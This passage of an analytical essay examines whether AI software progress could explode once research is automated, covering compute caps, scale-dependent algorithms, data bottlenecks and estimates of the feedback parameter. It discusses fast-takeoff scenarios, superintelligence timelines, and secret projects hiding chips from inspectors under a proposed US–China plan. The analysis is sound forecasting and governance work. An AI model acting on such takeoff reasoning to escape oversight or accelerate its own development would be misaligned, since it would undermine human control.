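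These predictions assume that only final training runs are limited. A shortage of chips would also reduce the compute for experiments and synthetic data, so it could slow progress under all three views.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

The closest thing to a natural experiment came in 2025, when GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had previously used around 100 times more training compute for each generation of GPT than for the last. Training compute had also grown slowly for other companies' best models, and in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most leading models used less than three times as much as GPT-4. The compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, or about 56-fold over that period, but those runs did not always produce the best models.

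Capabilities kept improving. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose by about 14 to 16 points a year, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on it in September 2026. An April 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that 6.5 index points correspond to a 2.72-fold increase in effective compute. On that assumption, a gain of 14 to 16 points a year means effective compute grew roughly nine- to twelvefold a year. The training compute of most leading models grew less than 1.6-fold a year up to September 2025. At a κ of 0.39, that growth would have raised the Transformer's advantage by at most 1.2-fold a year. The conversion is rough and the periods only partly overlap, but larger final runs of an old design probably explain little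 of this progress.

That does not establish the cause, because OpenAI's choice to use less compute resulted from better methods. Most language models had used about 100 times more compute for initial training than for post-training. Around September 2024, new techniques for training reasoning models made it far more useful to expand post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer spends $200 million on initial training and $2 million on post-training. Tripling post-training would cost another $4 million and improve the model at least as much as tripling initial training, which would cost another $400 million. With the new techniques, the developer could match the original model by spending $20 million on initial training and $2 million on post-training, about a ninth of the original cost.

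OpenAI could have applied these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the post-training data, and that competition, especially from Anthropic's coding models, gave it reason not to wait. Little evidence suggests that larger initial training had stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow extrapolated from eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as its compute predicted.

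Each view can explain the episode. Reasoning training was a new method, which fits the research-effort view. Laboratories also spent heavily on the new tasks and examples it needed, which fits the data view. The compute view fits too, because reinforcement learning probably works better on more capable models and its own compute was growing very fast, tenfold every four months by one estimate that Epoch AI cites. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1% of the compute for initial training to 100% in eight months, so developers could not have kept up the pace for long without larger total budgets.

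Other uses of compute were growing too. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so it probably ran more experiments even as its final training run shrank. Models also used more compute to answer questions, which can raise benchmark scores without adding to training compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

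Even the comparison of final runs depends on what an analyst counts, since the usual compute figure for a distilled model leaves out the training of the larger model it was distilled from. Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3, a reasoning model, from GPT-4.5. The pause in compute growth may also have been brief, since Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. If GPT-6 Astra did use more, some of the later rise in the index came from larger runs.

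The episode is good evidence that capabilities can improve quickly for a year or two without larger final training runs. It is almost no evidence of what would happen if compute for experiments, reinforcement learning and inference stopped growing as well.

### A forecast that ties algorithms to compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models a slowdown in all of a laboratory's research and development compute. It forecasts METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do software tasks that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

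In their model, the horizon Y depends only on effective compute, A × C. Efficiency A follows the idea-production equation, with experiment compute K as the only research input. If K grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast, where r is the feedback parameter. The growth rate of the horizon is then

g_Y = γ × (g_C + r × g_K)

Here γ is the power at which the horizon rises with effective compute. The estimate is 0.454, so doubling effective compute makes the horizon about 1.37 times as long. If training and experiment compute both grow at a rate g, the equation becomes

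g_Y = γ × (1 + r) × g

Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon, and if compute stops growing, the horizon eventually stops growing too. Limiting compute only for final training runs would slow its growth less. If experiment compute kept growing, the horizon would still grow about half as fast as before, assuming r is 0.95, a value from Ho and Whitfill's work on OpenAI.

The delay forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumes that compute keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. On that path, compute growth stays close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Agents would reach a one-week horizon about two years later than the old trend implies. They would reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay for one-month tasks at 80% reliability would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed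 more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

The forecast depends on γ staying constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but use nearly the same methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in horizons within each family and benchmark, or 95% after correcting for how well each model divided its compute between size and data. They estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks. The trend also flattened somewhat for the largest models, and allowing for this increased the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

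The model rests on the assumption that more experiment compute leads to better algorithms, and none of this tests that link. The historical trend cannot confirm it either, because compute, staff and data spending all grew between 2019 and 2025. When the model includes researchers' labour, halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without it. But in that version staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year, and it does not cover AI systems taking over the research. The acceleration in the April 2026 report also fits poorly with a model built on steady growth in both compute and the horizon.

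The GPT-5 episode is consistent with the model, since OpenAI's total research compute rose. Efficiency gains in the model are the same at every scale, so it does not represent Gundlach and colleagues' view. Adding innovations whose gains depend on scale would make progress more sensitive to the size of final training runs.

Compute growth may slow because larger data centres take longer to build and investors are unsure of their returns. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* suggests that laboratories could still expand training runs fivefold a year for another one to two years by using a larger share of their chips for training. That would leave a smaller share for experiments. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, and that natural text will run out at around the same time. If both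 happen together, researchers could not tell from a slowdown in progress alone whether compute or data had caused it.

### How long a cap on training runs would hold

Governments could also stop the growth of training runs by law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal that Forethought discusses, would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOPs. It assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Because that would steadily weaken the cap, the proposal would also ban some research on algorithms.

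Forethought argues that the cap would remain effective for longer than the threefold rate suggests. If much of the past gain came from using the same innovations in larger runs, that part of the gain would end when runs stopped growing, and governments would have less need to police research. The table shows how long it would take for a run of 10²⁴ FLOPs to match today's runs of 10²⁶ FLOPs.

| Annual gain in efficiency | Basis | Years until 10²⁴ FLOPs is enough |
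|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | Anson Ho's best guess, including post-training | 2 |
| 3-fold | The proposed agreement | 4.2 |
| 1.9-fold | Forethought's 13-month doubling time | 7.2 |
| 1.6-fold | Patel and Han's small runs, and the NanoGPT speedrun | About 10 |

The slower rates may not apply to the proposed cap. Forethought's 13-month figure is for runs of 10¹⁸ FLOPs, a millionth of the cap's size. With compute fixed at 10²⁴ FLOPs, progress would have looked faster, because the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule would have saved far more compute at that scale. Those gains would not recur, but the cap leaves plenty of room for another innovation of that kind, since the original Transformer experiments used far less compute than it allows. A comparable discovery could make the cap ineffective within a year or two, but the cap might work for a decade without one.

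A cap on training compute could weaken suddenly. Reasoning training, for example, recently cut the compute needed roughly tenfold, equal to about two years of progress at threefold a year. Developers under a cap could also spend more compute on each answer and keep improving their data. Forethought's inference relies partly on the belief that reinforcement learning works much better at larger scale, which Forethought admits is not firmly established. However, a cap would stop developers from training ever larger models to distil into small ones, although they could still distil models that already exceeded it.

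### Restraining algorithms while training runs grow

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends instead that the United States and China locate nearly all AI chips, move them to data centres that both can inspect, and delay superintelligence until 2040. Training runs would keep growing, and the two governments would try to make larger runs the main source of improvement rather than better algorithms. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, gives one reason for concern about algorithms. If they improve enough, a dangerous system might need only the kind of hardware a university owns, and neither country could be confident that the other was not hiding such a system.

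According to Forethought, the largest training runs would reach 10³² FLOPs by 2035, a millionfold increase. That is growth of about 4.6-fold a year from 2026, close to the present rate. Forethought expects this growth to make scale-dependent methods increasingly hard to overlook.

How much a method's gain grows with compute depends on the method. Over a millionfold increase in compute, a gain that rises as fast as the Transformer's would grow about 220-fold, while one that rises like that of mixture-of-experts models would grow two- to fourfold. A method that saves 1.2-fold today would then save about 260-fold in the first case and three- to fivefold in the second. If poor settings wasted two-thirds of the new method's compute, the measured saving in the second case would be 0.9- to 1.6-fold, and researchers might still pass over the method. There is evidence of the steeper rise only for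 the Transformer, and that evidence is a long extrapolation.

The plan could also work even if researchers discover better methods. Both governments would set a ceiling on capabilities and raise it together, so a company with a more efficient algorithm would reach the ceiling at lower cost but could not legally go beyond it. The greater risk is a secret project. The planners estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, which leaves 1.5% that a government might hide.

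Scale-dependent methods would help such a project less than they helped the licensed companies. If the gain grew as C^0.39 and the secret project's runs were 1.5% as large, it would get only about a fifth of the companies' gain. Companies in the scenario would therefore be steered towards methods that need a lot of compute or are otherwise hard to copy. A scale-invariant method would be more dangerous because the AI Futures Project wants all AI research to be public, so a secret project could use the method and get its full benefit.

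## How the attribution changes the feedback parameter

Forecasters usually estimate the feedback parameter, r, by dividing the growth rate of measured efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This attributes the whole gain to research effort. If part of the gain came from larger training runs, or from human experts whom AI systems cannot replace, the same growth rates imply a lower r for a laboratory that automates its research on a fixed stock of chips.

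The exact value of r matters most near 1. In the simplest model, the number of AI researchers that the chips can run doubles whenever software efficiency doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, but twice as many researchers supply it, so it takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. At r = 1, every doubling takes equally long. At r = 1.5, each is 21% shorter than the last, so progress accelerates. At r = 0.8, each is 19% longer, so the boost from automation fades.

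For example, automation might cut the time per doubling from eight months to four. The next ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, would then take about a year and a half at r = 1.5, a little over three years at r = 1 and about eight years at r = 0.8. At r = 0.8, the time per doubling would return to eight months after a 16-fold gain.

### Taking out the growth of training runs

Larger training runs contribute κ × g_C to the measured growth of efficiency, g_A, where κ is the exponent linking training compute to measured efficiency and g_C is the growth rate of training compute. The rest, g_B, is the growth that would continue if training runs stayed the same size. On a fixed stock of chips g_C is close to zero, so the relevant feedback parameter is

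r = g_B / g_R = (g_A − κ × g_C) / g_R

where g_R is the growth rate of research effort.

An illustration in doublings a year shows how much this can matter. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, g_A is 1.5. For the part due to scale, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a company training ever larger models with unchanged methods would appear to gain 63% a year over the LSTM, which is 0.7 doublings. If research effort doubles once a year, then

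r = (1.5 − 0.7) / 1 = 0.8

instead of 1.5. The correction moves r from well above the threshold to below it.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI now guesses that efficiency grows tenfold a year, or 3.3 doublings. The same subtraction then lowers r from 3.3 to 2.6, still far above 1. Ho writes that replacing the older threefold estimate with tenfold should raise estimates of r several-fold, but the number of doublings a year rises only about 2.1-fold. He is also unsure how fast progress was before the recent rise of post-training. Since r is a ratio of long-run growth rates, a few years of unusually fast progress after a new technique would be weak evidence for a high r.

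The 0.7 is uncertain too. Gundlach and colleagues assume that training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, so 63% implies a κ of about 0.35, slightly below the 0.39 that follows from their fitted curves. They also tested a gap between the two scaling exponents that is 25% smaller or larger. If the Transformer's exponent stays fixed, κ then rises from about 0.27 with the smaller gap to 0.54 with the larger one, and r falls from just under 1 to 0.4. The statistical uncertainty in the eight-month figure matters more. Across its 95% interval, from 4.5 to 14.3 months, the corrected r falls from 2.0 to 0.1.

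Hernandez and Brown's measurement for image classifiers offers a rough check because their training runs shrank over time, so growth in training runs did not inflate the result. Efficiency in their study doubled every 16 months, or 0.75 times a year. Epoch AI's estimate of r for image recognition, 1.4, used an efficiency doubling time of nine months, which implies that effort doubled about 0.95 times a year. Dividing 0.75 by 0.95 gives an r of about 0.8. Other differences between the two studies could explain why this is lower than 1.4.

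### Which scale effect to subtract

The 63% figure applies only to a trend measured against methods as old as the LSTM. Subtracting 0.7 from Ho and colleagues' trend is reasonable because their data go back to 2012. But Ho's tenfold guess is about recent models, nearly all of which are Transformers, so subtracting the Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM from that guess probably removes too much.

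A better correction for recent models would use innovations whose gains are still growing relative to recent methods. For mixture-of-experts models, larger runs add only 10% to 18% a year, or 0.1 to 0.2 doublings. A correction of that size would leave r above 3. The true correction may be larger, because reinforcement learning probably also works better at scale, but nobody has measured by how much.

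Subtracting the 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to scale-dependent changes would also be a mistake. It would cut r from 1.5 to about 0.2, but the 88% includes what developers gained as soon as they adopted the Transformer, about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels in the newest version of the study. Researchers produced that initial gain by inventing the Transformer, and only its later growth came from larger training runs.

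### When experiment compute is fixed as well

Automating research multiplies the number of researchers but not the chips on which they test their ideas. Ho and Parker Whitfill put compute's share of research spending at about two-thirds. If that is also its weight in research effort, then

R = K^(2/3) × L^(1/3)

where K is experiment compute and L is research labour. When software efficiency doubles, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers, but with K fixed, research effort rises only 1.26-fold. That is a third of a doubling, so the feedback is a third as strong. Ho and Whitfill conclude that this correction puts all their estimates of r below 1.

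The table applies both corrections, assuming that effort has doubled every year and that scale accounts for 0.7 doublings. The 2-fold and 50-fold rows show the ends of Ho's 80% interval.

| Annual growth in efficiency | r as usually calculated | r at fixed training compute | r with experiment compute fixed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2.8-fold (eight-month halving) | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.27 |
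| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.6 | 0.87 |
| 50-fold | 5.6 | 4.9 | 1.6 |

Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, which count growing experiment compute as research effort, give an r of only 0.95 before either correction. Subtracting 63% annual growth for scale lowers r to about 0.5, and holding experiment compute constant lowers it to about 0.2. At 0.2, each doubling would take more than ten times as long as the last.

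The weight given to compute can determine the result. In a footnote to *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, Forethought assumes that labour accounts for about half of research progress, so ten times the labour makes software progress about three times faster. With a weight of one half, the 10-fold row ends at 1.3 instead of 0.87. Using any fixed weight assumes that labour and compute are neither strong substitutes nor strong complements, and estimates of the elasticity of substitution between them contradict each other.

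In its work on compute bottlenecks, Forethought does not find the objection convincing. One reason is that better software can make experiments cheaper. If each doubling of efficiency also stretches the fixed experiment compute by φ doublings, the factor of one third becomes

1/3 + (2/3) × φ

At φ = 1, the compute needed for experiments falls as fast as software improves, and the correction disappears. If r is 2.6 before this correction, a φ of only about 0.07 keeps the feedback above 1. If r is 0.8, the feedback is below 1 even at φ = 1. Whether the feedback stays above 1 therefore depends on the scale of training runs if efficiency has grown 2.8-fold a year, and on the compute needed for experiments if efficiency has grown tenfold a year.

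Experiment compute and training compute are separate bottlenecks, though discussions often merge them. A commenter on Ho's essay in Epoch AI's newsletter said that experiment compute would obviously be a bottleneck, and asked why Ho had not specifically named training compute. Ho replied that he had meant both, and that the useful question was how much these bottlenecks would reduce the chance of a very large gain within a year.

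### Who supplies the data

If better data caused much of the progress, its effect on r depends on who produces the data and whether AI systems could do that work. Any growth that only people can supply must also be subtracted from the numerator. Patel and Han measured an annual gain of 1.51-fold, or 0.6 doublings, from better corpora. If AI systems could do none of that work, the r of 2.6 from Ho's tenfold guess would fall to 2.0. But most of the corpora they tested were made by filtering, which automated researchers could probably improve by trial and error. Human experts, who would be harder to replace, mainly produce examples and practice tasks for post-training, and nobody has measured how much that work contributes.

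An industry now supplies this labour. Forethought cites reports that Mercor, a marketplace for credentialed experts, had annualised gross revenue of about $2 billion by mid-2026. It cautions that suppliers' revenue overstates the amount of expert work in frontier training, because it includes the platforms' margins, less skilled work and sales to other customers.

Leaving these experts out of research effort also inflates r. For example, if researchers and hired experts each have a weight of one half, and researchers' effort doubles once a year while experts' effort doubles twice, total effort doubles 1.5 times a year. The uncorrected r in the eight-month case then falls from 1.5 to 1.0, and the r at fixed training compute falls from 0.8 to about 0.5.

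Forethought expects AI systems to take over much of the data work needed to improve AI research. A laboratory can observe where its AI systems fail at research, then have other AI systems spend a long time writing better demonstrations, tests and practice tasks. Human experts could help until fairly late. More data would not be essential, because better software by definition reaches the same capability with less compute and data, and researchers can reuse one dataset in many experiments.

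### Whether data slows every step equally

Forethought concedes that two kinds of data shortage would slow an explosion. The first is that once models exceed the best human experts, laboratories can no longer improve their data by collecting human work. The second is what it calls a paradigm tax. AI systems learn today's methods from millions of tutorials, discussions and pieces of code. If they invented a replacement for the Transformer, they would have no such material to learn it from, and their research ability could fall back below that of humans. Adding a few papers about the new method to the training data would help little, because current models need many varied examples to learn a concept well.

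Forethought argues that both shortages would slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. With them, the step from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI might take six months instead of four, and the next step, to superintelligence, six weeks instead of one month. Each step would take 50% longer, but the second would still be a quarter as long as the first. In the idea-production equation, this would lower θ, which sets the overall pace, and leave r unchanged. Forethought would be surprised if such shortages more than doubled the explosion's length.

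The argument depends on the handicap being the same at every step. If better demonstrations require AI systems to think for longer and longer, data work will use a growing share of the fixed supply of chips. Each step would then be harder relative to the last, and r would fall. If data instead becomes gradually harder to improve as it approaches the level of the best humans, a growing drag has already slowed past progress. That drag would disappear above that level, and r would rise. Forethought considers this gradual increase less likely, because it expects the difficulty to jump when laboratories run out of human work to collect.

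The former GovAI researcher Tom Reed expects missing data to cause longer delays, stretching an explosion by several years. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published in the publication Transformer, he argues that much of the knowledge needed for AI research exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. Even if every employee at the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and described their work, he thinks a laboratory would need months of recordings and would probably fail at first. A software explosion doesn't require making chips, but the same objection applies to designing experiments and choosing which ideas to pursue.

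Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, a company that builds practice tasks for AI laboratories. He says a shortage of experts is already holding this work back. For example, training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read requires people skilled at writing such attacks, and his company can draw on only a few. Tom Davidson of Forethought replies, "The market economy will find a way." Money can attract more experts, but training new ones takes time, and the argument for an explosion requires AI systems to replace them eventually.

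A commenter on Ho's essay raises diminishing returns as a further objection. The commenter expects laboratories to have spent tens of billions of dollars on practice tasks by the time they automate research. Automated researchers would then start after the easy improvements had been made, so the commenter does not expect an explosion. The commenter also notes that whenever progress seemed about to slow over the past five years, laboratories found another source of gains, such as human feedback or letting models think for longer. Those discoveries are evidence against a fixed limit, although each came with growing spending on data or compute.

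Better data could still provide a way around the limit on training compute. Ho raises the possibility that better practice tasks alone could drive an explosion, since they might improve models without larger final training runs. He adds that the gains from better data could also depend on scale, in which case training compute would still limit progress.

### Scale-dependent ideas still had to be discovered

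Subtracting the effect of larger runs may give researchers too little credit. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, a developer able to train with 1.3×10²² FLOPs every year from 2012 to 2023 would still have seen the full 3,360-fold efficiency gain, most of it immediately after adopting the Transformer. A developer who stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOPs might have gained only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold the paper attributes to a decade of chip improvements under Moore's law. These gains correspond to 1.1 and 0.4 doublings a year. If research effort doubled once a year, r would therefore be 1.1 at the larger scale and 0.4 at the smaller one, even though both developers used the same discoveries.

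A laboratory that automates research today would start with very large training runs. If its researchers can find ideas whose gains are already large at that scale, they will get those gains immediately, and subtracting past growth in the size of training runs would make r too low. The subtraction is right if researchers notice an idea only when training runs become just large enough for it to help. New ideas would then start with small gains, which would not grow while compute stayed fixed. The Transformer supports the first possibility, because it was already several times as efficient as the LSTM in tiny models, while Forethought's argument that larger runs make good ideas easier to notice supports the second.

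James Tillman, who wrote Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms, argues that scale dependence could move a forecast in either direction. It lowers the forecast because past progress at fixed compute was slower. With effort doubling once a year, the 13-month doubling time at 10¹⁸ FLOPs gives an r of about 0.9, even including the switch to the Transformer.

But scale dependence also makes the past a less reliable guide to future progress. Tillman imagines separate pools of ideas that become available as compute grows. Researchers working at 10³² FLOPs might find many methods that are useless at 10²⁷, so an explosion that began after further growth in compute could go faster than past progress suggests. He argues by analogy that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do calculations that no other primate can, and that there is probably more to gain from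 organising 10,000 people well than from organising ten.

These analogies make richer pools of ideas conceivable, but they provide no estimate of how rich. The argument is mainly a reason for wider uncertainty. It also gives little reason to expect an explosion already under way to continue, because a fixed stock of chips opens no new pools unless the laboratory devotes a larger share of them to a single training run. Otherwise, researchers would be using up the pool available when they started, and further ideas would get harder to find.

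### Low returns and a sudden takeoff

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes draws a different conclusion from slow progress. He thinks machine learning researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, unless somebody finds a fundamentally different approach. The opposing view is that every approach leaves room for a very large number of improvements, which together save orders of magnitude of compute but take many thousands of person-years to find. Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, have cut compute requirements less than tenfold since 2018. That is only about 0.4 doublings of efficiency a year, which supports his view.

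Byrnes expects a new type of AI to eventually replace language models. If developers quickly reach the efficiency limit of any approach, they would soon get nearly everything the new one could offer, and the jump to superintelligence could be sudden. He also expects the new approach to need little compute and no large training dataset, so developers could test improvements much faster than today. This route to a fast takeoff does not depend on a high r for language models.

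He does not consider the history of language models strong evidence, and says he may be misreading it. He adds that image recognition might show a different pattern. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain over seven years looks more like a long series of improvements than a quick approach to a limit. The rest of the argument depends on assumptions about a type of AI that nobody has built.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay expects a slower takeoff based on the same evidence. If software improvements on fixed compute soon run out, automated research would have a modest effect until laboratories added many more chips. The two conclusions are compatible because the commenter is discussing the returns to further research on existing methods, and Byrnes what happens after a new approach replaces them.

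Ho's judgement is closer to the commenter's. A software explosion would need either many new scale-invariant improvements or new methods with very large gains at the current scale. Ho thinks both are probably hard to find, because otherwise researchers would have found them already, though he accepts that far more capable AI researchers might succeed. The evidence has made him think an explosion is less likely, but he does not think the bottlenecks are strong enough to rule one out.

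Ho gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year, which is nearly 17 doublings, or one every 22 days on average. In the simplest model, a laboratory starting from tenfold annual progress would reach that improvement in about ten months at r = 2.6, but would need about twelve years at r = 0.87, the value with experiment compute fixed. Davidson, who is more sceptical of compute bottlenecks, gives a 10–40% chance to a gain of the same size in effective compute, so Ho's estimate falls within his range.
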